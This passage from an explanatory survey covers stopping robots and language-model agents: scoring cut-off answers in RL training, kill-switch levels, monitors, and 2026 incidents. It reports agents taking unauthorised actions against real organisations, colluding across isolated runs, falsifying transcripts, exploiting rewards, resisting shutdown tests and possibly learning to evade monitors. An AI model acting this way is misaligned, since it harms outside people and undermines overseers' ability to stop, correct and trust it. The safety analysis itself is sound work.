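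A false alarm is more serious here than in a system that brings the robot to a standing pose. Whenever Safe-Stop rejects a feasible stop, the robot falls needlessly, even if slowly, and someone may be standing next to it.

The paper reports that the combined check makes decisions more robust without slowing the robot's reaction. The stop policy and both networks also transfer to different tasks without retraining, because they do not depend on what the robot was doing before the stop command. The PRISM monitor, by contrast, learned the states of one task in one environment. But most unsafe stops in that environment were collisions with nearby objects, which a system meant for any task would need some other way to detect.

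When a fall is unavoidable, the robot can fall in a way that limits the damage. *SafeFall* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a policy for protective falls, based on how the robot's ordinary policy fails and a model of which parts break most easily. The researchers tested it on full-scale humanoids and suggest that it could allow bolder experiments, since a missed stop would destroy the robot less often. However, a policy trained to protect the robot might not protect a person it falls on.

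## Language-model agents: cut-offs, monitors and human shutdown

Unlike a humanoid robot, which may fall when it stops, a language model can stop after any word without harm to itself. Training software routinely cuts these models off, usually because an answer has grown too long, but it is hard to decide how to score the unfinished answer. Once a model can act on the internet, a person or a monitoring system also has to notice in time that it needs to be stopped.

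### An episode made of text

A language model writes in tokens, each a word or part of a word. In reinforcement learning, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the model is the policy. For a maths problem, the episode begins with the question and ends when the model produces a marker that means it has finished. A program checks the final answer and gives one reward for the whole episode.

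In an agent's episode, the model also writes commands. Other software runs each command and adds the result to the text before the model continues. An episode can involve hundreds of commands and last for hours.

Nobody could read all the text a language model produces in a large training run as it is generated. *DAPO* (2025) describes how researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong trained a model on competition maths. In each round, the model answered 512 questions 16 times, producing 8,192 episodes, each an answer of up to 20,480 tokens. An answer of that length is roughly 15,000 words of ordinary English and takes about an hour to read. If every answer reached the limit, one person would need about four years of full-time work to read a single round.

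*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a system that generates an estimated 480 answers a minute, although another figure in the example implies fewer than 200. Saunders and colleagues could slow an Atari game down until their overseer kept up, but slowing this system down in the same way would leave a lot of expensive hardware idle.

### How to score an unfinished answer

The most common automatic stop is a hand-written limit on answer length. It keeps a few endless answers from delaying the rest, but the algorithm still needs a reward for the answers the limit cuts off.

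The researchers behind *DAPO* started from an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). A correct answer earned a reward R of 1 and anything else earned −1. GRPO compares each answer with the others to the same question:

A = (R − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The algorithm makes every token of the answer more likely if the advantage, A, is positive and less likely if it is negative.

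Suppose the model answers a question four times. Two answers are right, one is wrong, and one was heading for the right result when it hit the limit. If the unfinished answer counts as a failure, the rewards are 1, 1, −1 and −1. Their average is 0 and their standard deviation is 1, so the unfinished answer gets an advantage of −1, the same as the wrong one. The algorithm then discourages all the reasoning in the unfinished answer, including the correct steps.

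The researchers tried leaving such answers out of the update, which they call overlong filtering. This treats the cut-off as neither a termination nor an ordinary truncation. GRPO does not estimate the value of a half-written answer, so it cannot fill in the missing reward. Ignoring the answer is the nearest substitute, much like the Twizy's "undo" command.

The table shows the scores on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition, as the researchers added one change after another.

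| Training method | Score |
|---|---|
| GRPO, with cut-off answers scored as failures | 30% |
| Cut-off answers ignored | 36% |
| Larger increases allowed for unlikely tokens | 38% |
| Gradual penalty for long answers | 41% |
| Equal weight for every token | 42% |
| Questions left out if all answers are right or all are wrong | 50% |

Ignoring the cut-off answers added 6 points, or about two more problems solved. Each score is an average over 32 attempts by the trained model, so it does not depend on one lucky attempt, but it does not measure how much the result would change if the researchers repeated the training.

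The gradual penalty gives the model some warning before the limit. It is zero up to 16,384 tokens, then rises steadily to 1 at 20,480. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens, halfway between the two, receives a reward of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

### What the model misses when cut-offs don't count

Some answers run too long because they have gone wrong. *DAPO* notes that excessively long answers often contain gibberish and repeated words. If the algorithm ignores every cut-off answer, the model gets no signal to stop rambling. Hard questions may also need the longest answers, and ignoring cut-off answers would then remove training data where the model most needs it.

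*VL Norm* (2025) found neither remedy effective when it tested the full *DAPO* method on an arithmetic puzzle. Filtering produced the longest answers of the methods compared, probably because there was no penalty for running over. The gradual penalty produced the shortest, which limited exploration and performance. The paper was promoting its own method and tested only one task here, with a model about a tenth the size, so the result doesn't overturn the 6-point gain. But it suggests that designers should retest the choice for each new task.

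*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives another reason for filtering, that training on cut-off answers teaches the model to stop in mid-sentence. This is less convincing because the software, not the model, ends the answer, so the algorithm has no stopping action to reinforce.

### Giving up before the limit

A learned stop rule could save more computation by predicting, partway through, which answers will fail. In an invented example, a model starts 1,000 answers of 20,000 tokens each, of which 200 would succeed. After 10,000 tokens, the rule abandons 70% of the answers that would fail and 5% of those that would succeed. This ends 570 answers halfway, which saves 5.7 million of the 20 million tokens but loses 10 successes.

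Losing 5% of the successes could harm training despite the saving of more than a quarter, because the lost successes are likely to come from hard questions, where even a good answer looks unpromising for a long time. If only one of 16 answers to a question is right, GRPO gives the right answer an advantage of about 3.9 and each of the others about −0.3. If the rule abandons the right answer and the algorithm scores it as a failure, all 16 rewards are the same and the model learns nothing from the question. In the final version of *DAPO*, the question would drop out of the round.

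Scoring abandoned answers as failures may also teach the model openings that the rule rates highly but that don't lead to correct answers, much as the Road Runner agent found a corner where the Blocker failed. If the algorithm ignores abandoned answers instead, the model gets less training signal against bad openings. A designer could let a small random share of the answers that the rule would abandon run to the end, which would at least measure how often the rule is wrong.

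### From one agent to a data centre

A length limit keeps an agent's output within a token budget, whether or not that output is harmful. A limit of 20,480 tokens does not stop a harmful command issued at token 500, though it does cut off a harmless answer that runs too long. A safety stop has to respond to what the agent is doing, and someone has to decide what it switches off.

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes a kill switch as a way to rapidly shut down processes that seem to be contributing to harm. It can act on the hardware, on the network or on the software through which a model takes actions. At each level, a stop may be narrow or broad.

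| Level | Narrow stop | Broad stop |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Block one command | End the whole task |
| Access to the model | Cut off one user | Cut off every user |
| Network | Block one address | Disconnect many addresses |
| Hardware | Disconnect one chip | Cut the power to a data centre |

A broader stop is more likely to catch the agent responsible, but it also interrupts more unrelated people and programs. Whoever gives the order has to work out the source of the trouble, which stop would end it with the least disruption, who controls that stop and how to check that it worked. The person in control may not work for the model's developer. A company running an agent on rented computers can end the agent's task itself, but must ask the building's owner to cut the power.

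Shutting down an agent is fairly simple when the developer knows which machines it is using. In an interview for *What even is an AI kill switch?* (Hall, 2026), Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation calls a local cut-off "probably technically trivial", since someone can unplug a cable. He considers a worldwide shutdown almost impossible.

Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that each data-centre chip could require a regular message from the authorities, perhaps every minute, and stop working if none arrives. This reverses the usual default, so a broken connection would cause a false stop instead of a missed one. Because thousands of chips work together on a large training run, a single lost message might interrupt them all.

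### How long it took to notice

Incidents in 2026 provide some evidence on detection. Most occurred during evaluations, in which researchers test what a model can do without updating its weights. Stopping an evaluation can limit the damage, but the model learns nothing from the stop.

The *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives the clearest timeline. AISI ran a cybersecurity test 122 times on several models. In 10 runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, beginning on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines. They also disabled internal access to the most capable models.

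After an automatic alert, people decided to halt the evaluation. AISI's staff acted quickly once they knew, so a faster stop button would have saved at most an hour, while earlier detection could have saved up to three days. The institute had no dedicated real-time monitor for the evaluation and has since begun to introduce one.

A larger incident took place in an OpenAI evaluation earlier that month. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The main exchange began on the evening of 8 July, and the attack began on 11 July. Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July.

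The investigators, from the evaluation organisations METR and Redwood Research, do not know why the runs ended. A time limit on each run is unlikely, because large parts of two batches that started at different times ended at the same moment. Someone may have halted them, or a shared system may have failed. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's own response or some earlier incidents in training, so this case is poor evidence about how well anyone's stop worked.

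Other incidents came to light only when someone searched old records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first search of about 141,000 transcripts, which found three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case, from January, which the company found in August. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged, a job that would have taken one person about 77 working years at one minute per transcript. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

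Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a form on a Philadelphia police website. The model was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages at the time. The police learned of the tip 81 days later, when Anthropic told them. Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) relays a report that Anthropic itself took more than two months to discover it.

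Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the tip with several other kinds of unintended action and rates their real-world effect as minimal. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the company removed web access from all its internal tests, rather than only from the task responsible.

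| Incident | Start | First known detection | What ended or changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI evaluation | 25 July | Security monitoring, 28 July | Staff ended all runs within an hour of the alert |
| OpenAI evaluation | 8 July | Outside the investigation's scope | Many runs ended on 12 July, for unknown reasons |
| Earliest Claude incident | January | Search of old transcripts, August | The discovery led to a wider search |
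| False police tip | 18 July | Anthropic, over two months later | Anthropic cut web access in all internal tests |

In two of these cases, a defence that belonged to neither the developer nor the tester helped to prevent harm. In the AISI test, a maintainer of an open-source project rejected the malicious code that an agent had submitted. The police website's records showed the false tip marked as spam, and nobody had forwarded it to detectives.

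Searching old transcripts is also reliable only if they are accurate. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. A monitor therefore needs records that the agent does not control, such as the network traffic that exposed the AISI agent.

Many of the OpenAI agents had tasks that were impossible as set, and errors in some of AISI's evaluation prompts led agents to believe that theirs were too. An honest agent in that position can only fail or keep trying until time runs out. A rule that detected impossible tasks and ended the episode might therefore prevent some harm as well as save computation. It would not have been enough at AISI, where some agents behaved this way even with the instructions they needed.

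### Monitors that halt at once

Anthropic has since automated part of the response. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that monitors evaluations for attempts to break out of the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an action, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Because the task ends, the agent gets no further chance to find an action the classifier misses, whereas the Atari Blocker let the game continue.

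The main argument for halting an agent before investigating is speed. An agent that issues a command every ten seconds would issue 360 in the hour that AISI's staff needed to respond, and that was a quick response. A mistaken halt loses one attempt among many, which the evaluator can run again. The halt also happens outside the model, so it does not depend on the model's cooperation, and some models have not cooperated in shutdown tests.

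False stops add up in a large training run, however. Suppose that a monitor wrongly flags one harmless command in a thousand, and that each episode contains 100 commands. The chance that it interrupts a harmless episode is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 0.095

or nearly one in ten. In a round of 8,192 harmless episodes, it would end about 780. If a person spent two minutes on each alert, they would need 26 hours per round. A monitor can halt every episode it flags, but people may be able to review only a sample of its alerts.

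If training counts each halt as a failure, the model could also learn to hide the forbidden behaviour from the monitor. Anthropic built a similar classifier for its higher-risk training environments and modified it to avoid rewarding evasion, but gives no details of the change.

Training could leave halted episodes out of the update, as *DAPO* does with answers that are too long. The model would then gain nothing by fooling the monitor just to escape a penalty. But an attempt to cheat that the monitor missed could still earn the task reward, and the algorithm would reinforce it.

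### Pausing or undoing a training run

A model keeps what it learned in earlier episodes even when a later one is stopped. In February 2026, Anthropic saw signs that a model in training, Mythos Preview, was exploiting flaws in its rewards. It had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and to add excessive disclaimers to satisfy a reward for honesty. Anthropic restored a copy of the model from before the behaviour appeared, discarding three days of training, and changed the environments to prevent the model from learning it again.

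A pause can cover only part of training. After the July incidents, Anthropic stopped using its higher-risk training environments on unreleased models for several weeks while it built the new classifier. Most of the training had resumed by the end of August, but a person still had to check some environments. OpenAI also paused some training and releases, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), but neither company stopped altogether.

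A single classifier score would be a poor basis for decisions like these. Someone has to judge whether one environment is faulty or the model has picked up a general habit, and how much good training a rollback would lose. They usually have more time to decide, because a bad tendency in a model that is still in training and has no outside access does less immediate damage than a command sent to a real website.

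Human reviewers can also make mistakes. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, which left the environments in use for longer. The volume of work may have contributed, because by spring the company was producing environments faster than its systems could check them. When it froze all changes for about a month in April, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use. It has since begun to tighten the criteria for dismissing a warning.

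### Shutting down a service

Shutting down a deployed model interrupts the work of people who had no part in the incident, and programs that rely on the model may fail in ways its developer cannot foresee. If one customer's agent is causing the harm, cutting off that customer may be enough. Feldgoise and colleagues argue that a broader, more disruptive stop may be justified when the incident is more extensive, for example when an agent has left its test environment without its developer's knowledge.

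This is the strongest case for a human decision, since a monitor of a single agent lacks the information needed to weigh these costs. But Nitzberg points out that people might also have to decide before they know all the facts. Vermeer adds that a shutdown is costly for the company that orders it, which discourages companies from using a switch even when it is easy to build. A developer that waits for certainty to avoid a false stop could let a fast-moving incident spread.

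Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School told Hall that companies need to decide in advance how to respond. They could agree, for instance, that a monitor may end any single task, that the engineer on duty may cut off a model's network access, and that only a senior manager may close a public service. If the manager did not object by a set deadline, the service would close, so the stop would still happen if the manager could not be reached.

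The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in the summer of 2026, would require developers of advanced AI to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. It was still in committee in mid-September. Feldgoise and colleagues note that some American proposals would also let government officials order a shutdown. An official would not bear the company's commercial losses, but would probably know less about the system and would depend on the company to report the incident.
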